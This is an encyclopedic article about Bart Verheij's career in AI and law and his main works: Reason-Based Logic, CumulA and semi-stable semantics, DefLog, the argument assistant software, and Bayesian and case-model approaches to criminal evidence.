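# Bart Verheij: career and main works in artificial intelligence, argumentation and law

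## Career, posts and collaborators

Bart Verheij is a Dutch artificial intelligence researcher and a full professor at the University of Groningen, where he holds the chair of artificial intelligence and argumentation. He trained as a mathematician and received his doctorate at Maastricht in 1996. Since then he has worked on formal models of argument, often testing them on the law. He belongs to the Multi-Agent Systems group of the university's Bernoulli Institute and, according to the university, has more than 150 peer-reviewed publications. He led the department of artificial intelligence from 2018 to 2024. The university's *Management* page lists Matthew Cook as its present head.

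His work lies where two research fields overlap. Researchers in AI and law model legal reasoning by computer and build software for legal work. Those in computational argumentation use formal models and software to study arguments and counterarguments on any subject. Many researchers work in both fields. Henry Prakken, a Dutch colleague who appears at several points in Verheij's career, describes them in Utrecht University's *Computational models of argumentation* as his two main fields, "together and overlapping".

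Both fields have to deal with defeasible arguments, which support their conclusions but can lose that support when new information arrives. In his dissertation, *Rules, Reasons, Arguments*, Verheij (1996) credited H.L.A. Hart with introducing the term "defeasible" in 1948 and explained the idea with a story. On his way to work in winter, John sees people skating on a lake and realises that the ice is thick enough. His colleague Mary is not at the office, and Harry tells him that she always takes the day off to skate once the ice will bear it. John concludes that she has done so today, and that he will not finish his work, because he never can when she is away. An hour later Mary's boss, Anne, tells him that she has forbidden Mary to take the day off and that Mary is in a meeting.

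John must then give up both conclusions, although the ice is as thick as before and he reasoned sensibly from what he knew. He had been justified in drawing them, even though they were false from the start. A deductive proof cannot fail in this way, because no later proof makes an earlier one unacceptable. Anne's ban is an exception to a rule, but arguments can also fail because they conflict. Mary, deciding for herself, might weigh trouble at the office against one of the year's few chances to skate. If two proofs contradict each other, some premise must be false, but Mary's two arguments can both start from true premises, and she still has to decide which matters more. Lawyers regularly deal with such exceptions and conflicts, and Verheij said their practical methods were among the things that had drawn researchers to the subject.

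### From algebraic geometry to argument

Verheij first specialised in algebraic geometry, the study of geometric shapes defined by polynomial equations, at the University of Amsterdam. He received his master's degree in 1991, and that summer he completed a report on moduli spaces of curves and their cohomology, a topic with links to Edward Witten's work in theoretical physics. He then decided against a research career in algebraic geometry. In 1992 he started as a doctoral researcher at the Rijksuniversiteit Limburg, now Maastricht University.

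The post spanned two departments, Computer Science and Metajuridica, which was part of the Faculty of Law. He first worked on multimedia information retrieval, the search for material in collections that mix text with images or sound, and moved only gradually to argumentation. The law faculty took some getting used to. He told Posthuma for *Organize AI in the same way as the law* (2026) that he had arrived as a "hardcore mathematician" and that suddenly everything was about society and how to organise it.

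Verheij's supervisor (*promotor*, in the Dutch system) was Jaap van den Herik, and his co-supervisor (*copromotor*) was Jaap Hage. Verheij thanked Van den Herik for giving him the chance to become a researcher and for insisting on self-criticism. He and Hage published together from 1993 to 2011, and their collaboration produced Reason-Based Logic, the dissertation's account of rules and reasons. The other half of the dissertation is CumulA, a model of argumentation as a series of stages in which the status of an argument can change. Hage was sceptical of the model at first and teased Verheij by calling the stages *wolkjes* (little clouds). The name CumulA came from this nickname, by way of *cumuli*.

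Verheij spent the summer of 1996 at Washington University in Saint Louis. Ron Loui, a computer scientist there who worked on defeasible reasoning, had invited him and left him free to finish writing. Verheij defended his thesis in Maastricht on 5 December 1996. The committee included John Pollock and Prakken, both central to the field. Pollock was a philosopher at the University of Arizona whose program OSCAR was meant to argue as people do or should. Prakken was then at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam.

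A project on tort, the law of liability for harm done to others, followed in 1997. Its purpose was to apply recent theoretical insights into legal reasoning to a specific area of law. The Dutch National Programme for Information Technology and Law funded it. Verheij became an assistant professor at Maastricht in 2000 and moved to Groningen as a senior assistant professor in 2004, according to the career summary in the University of Groningen's *prof. dr. H.B. (Bart) Verheij*.

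### Groningen, the chair and the department

Verheij has been based in Groningen ever since. In the academic year 2013–2014 he was a resident fellow at CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, which Stanford's AI laboratory and law school run together. While there he helped to organise a symposium, *Trial With and Without Mathematics*. In the autumn of 2016 he was an invited researcher at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, for a programme on probability and statistics in forensic science. From 2012 to 2017 he also led a project on arguments, scenarios and probabilities in criminal evidence, funded by NWO, the Dutch research council.

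In 2016 the University of Groningen appointed Verheij to the chair of artificial intelligence and argumentation at the rank of associate professor. He delivered his inaugural lecture, *Arguments for good artificial intelligence*, on 12 September 2017. He became senior associate professor in 2019 and full professor in 2022. Stanford Law School's *Bart Verheij*, a speaker's biography from around 2018, therefore lists him as both associate professor and holder of the chair.

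Verheij held his chair before his institute, the Bernoulli Institute, existed. In January 2018, *Bart Verheij* (2018), a profile from the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL), still listed him at ALICE, Groningen's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Engineering. The Bernoulli Institute, a merger of ALICE with the Johann Bernoulli Institute for Mathematics and Computer Science, started on 1 June 2018, according to the University of Groningen's *New all round research institute for mathematics, computer science and artificial intelligence* (2018), and officially opened on 1 November. Verheij became head of the AI department that year and sat on the new institute's board until 2024.

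### Collaborators and doctoral students

Prakken, an examiner of Verheij's thesis, began publishing with him ten years after the defence. In the forensic project they co-wrote papers and jointly supervised doctoral students. Prakken is now a full professor of AI and law at Utrecht University.

Verheij and Prakken, with Jan Broersen, supervised Floris Bex's master's thesis at Utrecht in 2005. Bex received his doctorate with distinction from Groningen in 2009 for a theory of arguments, stories and criminal evidence. His supervisors were Prakken and Peter van Koppen, and Verheij was co-supervisor, according to the University of Groningen's *PhD supervision* list. Bex was already writing papers with Verheij in 2006 and continued to do so long after the doctorate. He has since become a professor at Utrecht and Tilburg and scientific director of the Dutch police's AI laboratory, according to Girona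 Evidence Week's *Floris Bex*.

Two of Verheij's regular co-authors, Rineke Verbrugge and Davide Grossi, are colleagues in Groningen. Verbrugge has published with him since 2012, at first mainly on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what somebody else knows or wants. She was the senior partner in that work and supervised Harmen de Weerd's doctorate, with Verheij as co-supervisor. Grossi has written with him since 2020 on reasoning from past legal cases. Silja Renooij, at Utrecht, has written with him since 2013, first on Bayesian networks (graphs of uncertain events with probabilities that show how each depends on others) and later on whether learning systems reach their decisions on proper grounds.

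The completed doctorates show who did what.

| Year | Doctoral researcher | Subject | Verheij's role | Other supervisors and co-supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Bram Roth (Maastricht) | Legal reasoning by comparison of cases | Co-supervisor | H.F.M. Crombag |
| 2009 | Floris Bex | Arguments, stories and criminal evidence | Co-supervisor | Prakken, Van Koppen |
| 2015 | Harmen de Weerd | Simulated agents with a theory of mind | Co-supervisor | Verbrugge |
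| 2016 | Charlotte Vlek | Bayesian networks and scenarios in criminal cases | Supervisor | Verbrugge, Prakken, Renooij |
| 2017 | Sjoerd Timmer (Utrecht) | Argumentation as an aid to forensic Bayesian networks | Supervisor | John-Jules Meyer, Prakken, Renooij |
| 2017 | Jacky Visser (Amsterdam) | A dialogue game for critical discussion | Co-supervisor | Frans van Eemeren, Francisca Snoeck Henkemans |
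| 2022 | Atefeh Keshavarzi Zafarghandi | Abstract dialectical frameworks, a family of formal argument models | Supervisor | Verbrugge |
| 2023 | Hamed Ayoobi | Learning through argumentation, and robot vision | Supervisor | Ming Cao, Verbrugge, Hamidreza Kasaei |
| 2024 | Heng Zheng | Arguments, legal cases and what makes a case hard | Supervisor | Grossi |
| 2024 | Cor Steging | Responsible AI and the alignment of learning with reasoning | Supervisor | Renooij |

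Up to 2015, Verheij was always the co-supervisor. His role changed at about the time he received the chair, and from Vlek's defence in October 2016 onwards he was a full supervisor, except in Visser's case. Ludi van Leeuwen, a doctoral researcher under Verheij, Verbrugge and Renooij, has continued the work on criminal evidence. At Utrecht, Wijnand van Woerkom has worked on case-based reasoning under Prakken, Grossi and Verheij.

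### Journals and societies

Verheij is co-editor-in-chief of *Argument and Computation*, a journal for computational argumentation. He and Pietro Baroni of the University of Brescia had taken over by June 2016, when they thanked their predecessors in an editorial (Baroni and Verheij, 2016). The journal changed publisher at the same time and became free to read, and authors would pay no fees for at least two years, according to COMMA's *Argument & Computation*. Verheij is also a section editor for law and logic at *Artificial Intelligence and Law*.

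IAAIL, the field's international association, dates from 1987. It supports the second journal and runs the field's main conference, ICAIL. Verheij was program chair of ICAIL in Rome in 2013 and president of the association in 2018–2019. He gave his presidential address, *Artificial intelligence as law*, in Montreal in June 2019. In *Message for the beginning of the new EC tenure from Enrico Francesconi*, his successor credited his term with closer ties to researchers in China and with presenting AI and law to the wider AI world as a source of explainable and responsible methods. Verheij's teaching supports the point about China. He first lectured in Guangzhou in 2013, and he taught at spring schools there in 2018 and in Changsha in 2019.

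COMMA (Computational Models of Argument) is a conference held every two years, the argumentation counterpart of ICAIL. Verheij was program chair of the 2012 conference in Vienna and a member of the steering committee that year. He later served two terms as the committee's president, in 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, and was succeeded by Matthias Thimm of the University of Hagen, according to COMMA's *Steering Committee* page.

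Verheij helped to organise the conference of JURIX, the Dutch foundation for legal knowledge-based systems, as a doctoral researcher in 1995 and again in 2018, when it was held in Groningen. He joined the foundation's board between the two conferences and was its vice-president and secretary from 2016 to 2024. He was also a board member and "community builder" at BNVKI, the Benelux Association for Artificial Intelligence, from 2016 to 2023, according to a later edition of the University of Groningen's *prof. dr. H.B. (Bart) Verheij*. He co-chaired the Benelux AI conference in Groningen in 2017.

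### Present roles

Verheij's posts at COMMA, JURIX and BNVKI and his headship in Groningen ended between 2023 and 2024. Most of the work he has taken on since involves bringing other disciplines into AI. On 1 January 2025 he became one of the first ten scholars of the Jantina Tammes School of Digital Society, Technology and AI, which connects Groningen's faculties on digital subjects. The ten came from eight faculties and colleges, including law, medicine and philosophy. According to the University of Groningen's *First JTS Scholars announced at JTS Year-End Event*, the scholars are meant to organise activities across disciplines and support research that links the university with society. Verheij told Posthuma that he is used to working across disciplines because he has worked in both a law faculty and a science faculty.

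He is also the figurehead of the science faculty's Digital Challenge. In that role he has spoken publicly about the AI Factory in Groningen, a data centre with a supercomputer that the European Union is helping to finance. Corporaal (2025) interviewed him and Ronald Stolk, who assembled the team behind the Dutch application, for *AI Factory in Groningen advances digital sovereignty*. Other organisations are building the centre, and its supercomputer should be running by January 2027.

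Verheij's newest post is in Hybrid Intelligence, a Dutch research programme on combining human and machine intelligence that runs from 2019 to 2029. Six universities take part, and the grant is about €20 million, according to Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*. Verheij co-coordinated the programme's research line on responsible hybrid intelligence from 2019 to 2023 and has been a member of its executive board since 2026.

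## Rules, reasons and arguments: the dissertation and the argument software

Verheij's *Rules, Reasons, Arguments* centers on two questions. The first is what role rules and reasons play in defeasible argument, and which of their properties matter when an argument fails. The second is how an argument's structure, its counterarguments and the stage of the discussion determine whether the argument still justifies its conclusion.

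### Reason-Based Logic

Reason-Based Logic deals with the question about rules and reasons. Hage started it, and its basic informal ideas were already in his 1991 theory of rational belief. In classical logic, if a conditional's condition holds, its conclusion follows immediately. Reason-Based Logic adds several steps between the condition and the conclusion, and most of these steps can fail.

1. A rule links a condition to a conclusion. It is valid if some community of reasoners generally accepts arguments that use it.
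2. Suppose the condition of a valid rule holds. If there is an exclusionary reason, a fact that puts the rule out of play in this case, the rule is excluded. Otherwise it is applicable.
3. An applicable rule does not apply automatically. The fact that satisfies its condition is a reason to apply it, but there may be reasons against applying it, and then the two sides have to be weighed.
4. If the rule does apply, the same fact becomes a reason for the rule's conclusion.
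5. The conclusion follows if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, provided that nobody has overlooked a reason against.

The weighing uses no numbers. The reasoner has to supply the information that one set of reasons outweighs another. The logic adds only the constraints that two sets cannot outweigh each other and that any set containing a reason outweighs an empty one. As far as Verheij knew, no earlier formalism had treated weighing qualitatively, and no other formalism included reasons for and against applying a rule.

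His running example is about a picnic. On Saturday evening John and Mary hear on national television that it will rain all Sunday. They accept the rule that the weather will be as the weather report predicts, and the rule's condition is met, so they seem to have a reason to expect rain. Mary then points out that the national report is bad at predicting the weather in their district. This is an exclusionary reason, which makes the rule inapplicable, so the report gives them no reason to believe anything about Sunday's weather.

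John's father, a farmer for more than twenty years, also expects rain, and they take him seriously. The next morning the sky is cloudless. There is now one reason for rain and one against, and no conclusion follows until John and Mary weigh them. They decide that what they see for themselves outweighs the father's opinion, and conclude that it will stay dry. If the television report had been reliable, it would have been a second reason for rain, and they would have had to weigh the reasons again, perhaps with a different outcome.

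On the way to the picnic they hear the local radio station predict rain before noon. The local report is good, so nothing excludes the rule and it is applicable. But if they apply it, they will have to believe in the rain and the trip will be spoiled. They treat this as a reason against applying the rule and let it prevail, so the forecast never becomes a reason for expecting rain. (It stays dry until they are back in the car.)

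The last step is odd as a model of belief, because ignoring a good forecast for being unpleasant looks irrational. It makes more sense in law, where applying a rule is an act that an official may have to defend. Verheij's legal example is a ban on sleeping in a station. If applying the ban to a particular lady would go against its purpose, that is a reason not to apply it, even though she did sleep there.

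People seldom know that a rule has no exceptions in a given case. From the rule that drunk drivers should be fined and the fact that John drove drunk, one would like to infer that John should be fined, but some unmentioned fact might exclude the rule, or be a reason against applying it or against the fine. Verheij handled this with a method related to Raymond Reiter's default logic. The method starts with a guess at the complete set of conclusions. It then derives what follows from the premises, treating a rule as applicable unless the guess includes its exclusion, and counting only the opposing reasons in the guess. If the derivation returns exactly the guessed set, that set is an extension, an acceptable set of conclusions. The drunk-driving example has one extension, in which John should be fined. Two rules that exclude each other produce two extensions, and a rule that excludes itself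 produces none.

### Rules and principles on one spectrum

Verheij used the logic to take a position in legal philosophy. Ronald Dworkin had drawn what he called "a logical distinction" between legal rules, which apply in an all-or-nothing way, and legal principles, which have weight. "A will is invalid unless signed by three witnesses" is a rule, and "No man may profit from his own wrong" is a principle. Conflicting rules contradict each other, whereas conflicting principles have to be balanced.

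Verheij gave rules and principles the same logical form. Both produce reasons, but they differ in how they affect the other rules and principles that bear on the same matter. When a typical rule applies, it excludes all the others, so its reason has no competition and the conclusion seems to follow directly. A typical principle excludes none of them, and its reason is weighed along with the rest. Most legal norms lie somewhere in between and exclude only some of the others.

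Under a Dutch tenancy rule, for example, the sale of a house does not end an existing lease. In making this rule, the legislator weighed the principle that people should be protected in the enjoyment of their homes against the principle that a contract binds only those who made it, and so would not bind the new owner. Whoever applies the rule should therefore not weigh these principles again, because they would then count twice.

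If the owner gives the house away instead of selling it, the rule's condition fails and the two principles are no longer excluded. A judge who weighs them as the legislator did will then reach the same result. This is one of Verheij's three reconstructions of reasoning by analogy. In another, the same two principles justify a new rule about donated houses. In the third, they are reasons for and against applying the sale rule itself, although its condition is not met. Only a logic that separates "applicable" from "applies" can express this third version.

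Prakken found a difficulty, which Verheij acknowledged in a footnote and agreed needed more study. When the sale rule applies but a further principle that does not underlie the rule also bears on the case, the two original principles remain excluded. They therefore cannot interact with the further principle, although sometimes they should. A follower of Dworkin could also reply that the old distinction remains under another name, as the difference between norms that exclude others and norms that do not. Verheij's claim survives this reply in the modest form he gave it in *Stellingen* (Verheij, 1996), the list of propositions that a Dutch doctoral candidate defends along with the thesis. *Stellingen* claims only that the differences Dworkin described do not require a strict logical distinction, and one working formal model is enough to support that.

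### CumulA and the stages of argumentation

CumulA models the process of argumentation. It leaves aside where rules come from and marks arguments as defeated or undefeated as people put them forward. An argument's status depends on its counterarguments and on its own structure. In sequential weakening, a chain of steps fails although no single step is at fault. For example, a heap of sand minus one grain is still a heap, but this step can't be repeated until the sand is gone. In parallel strengthening, reasons that are too weak separately succeed together. For example, a judge might spare a young first offender who has committed a robbery, or one who has injured somebody in a fight, but punish one who has done both.

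In 1995 Phan Minh Dung showed that much about argumentation can be analysed without considering the internal structure of arguments. His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. In *Two Approaches to Dialectical Argumentation* (1996), Verheij reduced his own model to these terms to compare it with Dung's.

- An attack is an ordered pair of arguments, in which the first challenges the second.
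- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if, whenever an argument attacks one of its members, some member attacks that argument in return.
- A conflict-free set is a stable extension if it attacks every argument outside it.
- The range of a set consists of its members and all the arguments they attack.
- A stage extension is a conflict-free set with maximal range, meaning that no other conflict-free set has a range that includes all of this one and more.
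- A semi-stable extension is an admissible set whose range is maximal among the admissible sets.

The range contains every argument that is either accepted or defeated. Dung's preferred extensions are admissible sets with as many accepted arguments as possible, whereas Verheij maximised the range.

If three arguments form a circle in which A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A, then any two of them conflict. The only conflict-free sets are therefore the empty set and the three single arguments. The set containing only A is not stable because it does not attack C, and by symmetry the other two single arguments are not stable either. The empty set attacks nothing, so there is no stable extension. The range of A is A and B, that of B is B and C, and that of C is C and A. None of these ranges includes another, so each single argument is a stage extension. But no single argument is admissible,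 because none attacks its own attacker, so the only semi-stable extension is the empty set.

The two answers suit different situations. An undefeated argument in a stage has to withstand only the attackers considered so far, so in a debate where nobody has mentioned C, it is reasonable to accept A and reject B. Once all three arguments have been raised, accepting A means ignoring a known objection, and the empty set is the better result. The same happens in every circle with an odd number of arguments. In an even circle, every second argument can be accepted, which gives two stable extensions.

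Verheij called semi-stable extensions "admissible stage extensions". Caminada gave them their present name in *Semi-Stable Semantics* (2006), where he also credited Verheij with the notion of range and proved that his own definition is equivalent to Verheij's. He remarked that the stages approach had found few followers, and that the work had received less attention than it arguably deserved because it was published at a small local conference.

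Caminada wanted a replacement for stable extensions that would work even when none exist. Suppose that B attacks C and C attacks D, while an unrelated argument A attacks itself. The sensible result is to accept B and D. But no conflict-free set can contain A, and no other argument attacks it, so A alone prevents any stable extension. The set of B and D is still semi-stable. When stable extensions do exist, they are exactly the semi-stable ones.

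Caminada's guarantee that a semi-stable extension always exists holds because he considered only finite frameworks. Verheij had published an infinite framework without one in 2003, and in 2009 he wrote up a simpler example. It has three infinite series of arguments, p, q and r, numbered from zero. Each q attacks itself and the p with the same number. Each r attacks all the other r's and every q with its own number or a lower one. An admissible set can contain only one r, which defends the p's up to its own number. The largest range with r5 includes the p's and q's up to number 5, the largest with r6 includes one more of each, and so on without end, so no range is maximal.

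### DefLog, Toulmin and argumentation schemes

The 2003 counterexample appeared in *DefLog*, a paper about a new logic of the same name. Verheij wrote there that Reason-Based Logic, with its special predicates and its facts written as terms, had become so unlike standard logic that he found it hard to see the connection. DefLog has only two connectives. One expresses that a statement supports another, and the other, called dialectical negation, expresses that a statement is defeated. All assumptions are provisional, and an assumption is defeated exactly when its dialectical negation follows from the assumptions that remain justified. Suppose, for instance, we assume that a suspect is innocent and that proof of guilt defeats this assumption. If someone then adds that guilt has been proved, the assumption of innocence is defeated, but the theory as a whole stays consistent. Because the connectives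 can be nested, one can also argue about support and attack themselves. For example, the fact that an object looks red supports the conclusion that it is red, but the fact that a red lamp is shining on it attacks that support, leaving open what colour the object is. Verheij later gave arguments another formal basis, in case models.

He also used DefLog to interpret Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument, which is popular with people who find formal logic too rigid. In Toulmin's best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant, a general statement that licenses this step, is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. A possible rebuttal is that both his parents were aliens. Toulmin had no counterpart to logical validity, which would test which claims stand once all the arguments have been given. In DefLog, the warrant supports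 the link between birth and nationality, the rebuttal attacks it, and the logic determines which claims stand. Verheij similarly treated Douglas Walton's argumentation schemes, which are patterns such as arguing from what an expert says, as semi-formal rules of inference with exceptions. Researchers can collect and organize these rules for each field, much as they gather knowledge for an expert system.

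### The argument software and its users

DefLog owed a good deal to a computer program. From 1998 Verheij wrote programs he called argument assistants. In *Virtual Arguments* (2005), the book that sums up this work, he compared them with word processors, which help people to write but do not write for them. An argument assistant keeps track of open issues, assumptions and the reasons on each side, and works out which statements are currently justified. *Automated Argument Assistance for Lawyers* contrasts this with automated reasoning, in which the machine takes over the reasoning from the user.

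The choice reflects Verheij's view that judges have to work out both the rules and the facts of a case, rather than simply match given rules to given facts. Rules have exceptions, the law has gaps, and sometimes it allows several answers, as when Dutch criminal law sets only a maximum sentence. A judge therefore starts with a rough theory of the case and improves it by looking for reasons for and against its parts. Software can help keep track of the theory and the reasons, but the lawyer still has to judge them.

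The first program, Argue!, ran on Windows 95. According to *Argument Mediation For Lawyers* (1998), it used a simplified version of CumulA. Users drew sentences, arrows and defeaters on the screen. The graphical interface was a weak point, and Verheij aimed for a more natural one in the successor, ArguMed. Version 2.0 (1999) allowed three moves: making a statement, giving a reason for a conclusion, and adding an exception that blocks the step from reason to conclusion. Justified statements appeared in dark bold type and unjustified ones in light italics. Users could attack only the link between a reason and its conclusion, not a statement itself. Removing this limit led Verheij to DefLog, the logic that ArguMed 3 (2001) uses to evaluate arguments in the background.

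Verheij had people try out both later versions, and an appendix to the book contains part of the test protocol for ArguMed 2.0. The evaluation of the DefLog version also followed a protocol and was qualitative. Such tests can show where users get stuck, but they cannot measure whether users argue better with the program than without it. Verheij later developed ArguGuide in Groningen with Maaike Schweers, Stijn Colen and Fokie Cnossen. It gives more attention to the content of arguments and less to diagrams. The team tested it on a case-solving task and found that its design produced a statistically significant improvement in performance. They published this in 2009, in what Verheij describes as a very short account.

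These tests bear on an objection to his own approach that Verheij quoted in 1996. Frans van Eemeren and his co-authors, comparing formal logic with Toulmin's simpler model, had written that formal logic takes a lot of effort to study, that its practical relevance is hard to see and that "the return on the effort spent is slight". Verheij conceded that much research on defeasible logic deserved this criticism, since it had begun with intuitive examples and turned into mathematics. He answered that formal models are precise enough for their errors to show, and that informal examples can partly make up for the drawback. His dissertation therefore gives an example about a picnic before the definitions. Without examples, he argued, a formalism has no interpretation and is much less useful. In one of the propositions in his *Stellingen*, he similarly wrote that researchers who justify a new logic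 only by a formal problem in a closely related one underrate the need for a clear view of what the new logic models.

The work on semi-stable extensions supports the point about precision, because without exact definitions nobody could have asked whether such extensions always exist, or found that they do not. But Van Eemeren's complaint was about practice, and good examples do not answer it. They make a logic easier to understand without showing that a lawyer gains anything by using it. In his dissertation, Verheij left that question for later and predicted that legal practice would force adjustments and compromises. He later wrote teaching material to improve the argument skills of Dutch law students, and called the experience very sobering and hence fruitful.

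ArguGuide provides the best evidence of practical benefit, showing that software built by argumentation researchers can help people solve cases. But it is weak evidence that the formal logic was responsible, because ArguGuide moved away from the argument diagrams through which ArguMed presents its logic to users. Testing the logic's contribution would require comparing users who have the logical evaluation with users who have the same program without it. The whole field had little evidence of practical benefit. In *A review of current defeasible reasoning implementations*, Bryant and Krause surveyed the existing programs and called for well-designed empirical evaluations to justify claims that they were useful in practice.

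## Arguments, stories and probabilities in criminal evidence

Verheij's early models are mostly about rules and what follows from them. A criminal court also has to establish what happened, from evidence that always leaves some doubt. *Proof with and without probabilities* (Verheij, 2017) cites an estimate that 5 to 10% of convictions in Dutch criminal trials are mistaken.

Several researchers have tried their methods on the same Dutch case, using invented names. Jenny Lourens died violently in a recreational area near Simonshaven, a village close to Rotterdam, while out with her estranged husband, Ed. Ed said somebody had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he woke to find her dead. A court convicted him of manslaughter in 2012. The police then linked the area to another man, Perry Sultan, who had killed three other women there. Near the spot where Jenny died,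 they found a pit like the ones an accomplice said he hid in. But nothing tied Sultan to her death, and in 2015 an appeal court convicted Ed again.

One way to reason about such a case is to argue step by step from the evidence. Ed had gunshot residue on his hands, so he had probably handled a gun, so he may have been the one who hit Jenny with it. Each step relies on a generalisation that can have exceptions, and writing the steps out shows where the doubts are. With dozens of pieces of evidence, though, it is easy to lose sight of the whole case. Comparing complete stories about what happened avoids this problem, and people find it much easier. But a persuasive story can be false, and researchers have done less to define exactly when one story is better than another.

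Probability theory offers a precise rule for weighing evidence, Bayes' theorem. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds of guilt = likelihood ratio × prior odds of guilt

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty, divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. If the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1,000 and the evidence is 100 times as likely under guilt, the odds rise to 1 to 10, still far from proof. But Prakken, Bex and Mackor (2020) point out in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, their comparison of the three approaches, that nobody has the numbers for most of the evidence in a trial. Bayesian analyses occasionally reach Dutch courts, and Hampson and van Leeuwen (2025) list three such cases, from 2015 and 2016.

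### Stories supported by arguments

Verheij began working on legal proof in Maastricht. In 2000 he wrote a text for Hans Crombag about anchored narratives, a theory that Crombag had developed with Willem Wagenaar and Peter van Koppen. According to this theory, a court should accept a story only if common-sense generalisations anchor it to the evidence. Verheij showed that this anchoring involves arguments. The work grew quickly in Groningen with Bex's doctoral research (2005–2009), which was part of a joint project with Prakken and Van Koppen.

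In Bex's hybrid theory, stories and arguments have different roles. A story starts from causes, such as a quarrel or a robbery, and leads to the facts it explains, such as Jenny's injuries. An argument starts from a piece of evidence and supports or attacks an event in a story. For example, Ed's statement supports the robbery, but the fact that nobody took the couple's valuables counts against it. *Arguments, Stories And Evidence* (2010) adds a list of critical questions about typical sources of doubt. An investigator asks whether the story is plausible, whether evidence supports or contradicts its parts, and whether another story would explain the same facts. The answers lead to new arguments or stories, and the investigator then asks the same questions about those.

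When Bex applied the hybrid theory to the Simonshaven case, he started with one story and ended with three, and more than 50 arguments. He found the story in which Ed was guilty better than the two in which he was innocent, and Ed had left some critical questions unanswered. The theory lacks a systematic account of degrees of uncertainty, so it can't determine how much better a story has to be before a court may convict. In *Taking the dialectical stance in reasoning with evidence and proof*, Bex and Walton (2019) stood by the choice to leave out such an account and presented the theory as an alternative to probabilistic models.

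### Putting stories into Bayesian networks, and getting arguments out

The forensic project that Verheij led from 2012 to 2017 added probabilities, using Bayesian networks. In such a network, each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events it directly depends on. Multiplying the entries that match a complete course of events gives the probability of that course, and software can then calculate how likely guilt is given the evidence.

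Charlotte Vlek's method starts from the competing scenarios and the evidence. The modeller gives each scenario its own node and connects it to nodes for the scenario's events, which connect to the evidence. Because the events are linked through the scenario node, evidence for one event also makes the others more credible. Templates for familiar crimes help show what a scenario is missing. A murder scenario, for instance, needs a victim, an intention and premeditation. In *Representing the quality of crime scenarios in a Bayesian network*, Vlek, Prakken and colleagues also built the quality of a scenario into the network.

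The result is a probability for each scenario, but a judge will struggle to read the network behind it. Vlek, Prakken and colleagues (2016), in *A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios*, therefore used the network to generate a structured text that reports the scenarios and their evidence. Vlek tried out both the construction and the explanation in case studies of murder. In her student thesis, *Modelling Criminal Fraud Cases in Bayesian Networks*, de Groot later tried the construction method on the conviction of a former Ministry of Defence employee for corruption and breach of secrecy, and found that the templates still gave useful guidance on how the elements interact. Case studies like these show that a modeller can apply the method to a real case, but not whether judges would decide better with the result.

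Sjoerd Timmer worked in the opposite direction. His algorithm takes a finished network, a conclusion of interest and the observed evidence. It first maps which events in the network could support the conclusion, and through which intermediate steps. It then uses the evidence to build arguments along those routes, so that a lawyer can read reasons instead of probability tables. Timmer also found a way to build argumentation schemes and their critical questions into a network.

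Neither method removed two well-known difficulties. The first is that a network needs many probabilities, with eight required for just one yes-or-no event that depends on three others. The second is that people tend to read the arrows in a network as causes, although formally they only encode probabilistic independence between events.

### Case models

Verheij's response was the case model. He presented the idea semi-formally in *To catch a thief with and without numbers* (2014) and first published the formal version in *Correct Grounded Reasoning with Presumptive Arguments* (2016). A case model consists of a finite set of cases and a preference order. Each case is a logically consistent description of how things may be, and no two cases can be true together. The order ranks all the cases, with ties allowed. An argument, which leads from premises to a conclusion, can then have three grades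 of validity:

- It is coherent if the premises and the conclusion hold together in at least one case.
- It is presumptively valid if they hold together in a case that is at least as preferred as every other case in which the premises hold.
- It is conclusive if it is coherent and the conclusion holds in every case in which the premises hold.

Every conclusive argument is also presumptively valid, and every presumptively valid argument is coherent.

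Verheij's example is Hitchcock's film *To Catch a Thief*. Jewel thefts on the Riviera resemble the work of Robie, a former burglar, who runs when the police confront him. He then sets a trap for the real thief and ends up fighting on a roof with Foussard, who falls to his death. Here is a cut-down version of the model, in which only one person can be the thief:

1. Robie is the thief. He ran from the police.
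2. Foussard is the thief. Robie ran, and the fight on the roof took place.
3. Foussard's daughter is the thief. Robie ran, the fight took place, and Foussard had a wooden leg.

Suppose the police prefer case 1 to case 2, and case 2 to case 3. At first they know only that Robie ran, which fits all three cases. Case 1 is preferred, so the argument that Robie is the thief is presumptively valid, but it isn't conclusive because he also ran in the other two. The argument that Foussard did it is merely coherent. Then the fight takes place. No case combines it with Robie's guilt, so the argument against Robie is no longer coherent. Case 2 is now preferred, so the argument against Foussard becomes presumptively valid. Finally, Robie points out that Foussard had a wooden leg and so could not have been the climbing thief. Only case 3 is left, so the argument against the daughter is conclusive.

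It is conclusive only because the model has no fourth suspect. Verheij's full version has seven cases and allows for the daughter's innocence until the police find the jewels where she said they were. He accepts that the general problem remains, because once only one possibility is left, any further doubt is about whether the model is complete. He would call such doubt unreasonable if the model's builders had been careful, critical and open-minded.

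Each case can be given a positive probability that respects the order, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The strength of an argument is the probability of its conclusion given its premises. Before the fight, Robie's guilt has a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it drops to 0, and Foussard's rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The wooden leg raises the daughter's from 0.4 to 1. An argument is coherent if its premises and conclusion have a positive probability together, and conclusive if its strength is 1. Other numbers in the same order would change the strengths between 0 and 1 but none of the grades. Verheij (2022) illustrated this in his slides by representing one order first by 3, 2 and 1, and then by a googolplex, a googol and 100.

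A presumptively valid argument can have a conclusion that is probably false. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the argument against Robie would still be presumptively valid before the fight, although the probability that he was innocent would be 0.6. A court that convicted on such arguments could convict people who were probably innocent. Verheij therefore equates proof beyond a reasonable doubt with conclusiveness.

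Case models can also represent attacks on the link between a reason and its conclusion, for which DefLog needed nested connectives. For example, a witness may say that a suspect was at the crime scene. The witness is right in the preferred case and mistaken in the other, which leaves open where the suspect was. If the mistake comes to light, the argument that the suspect was at the scene fails, but it doesn't follow that the suspect was elsewhere.

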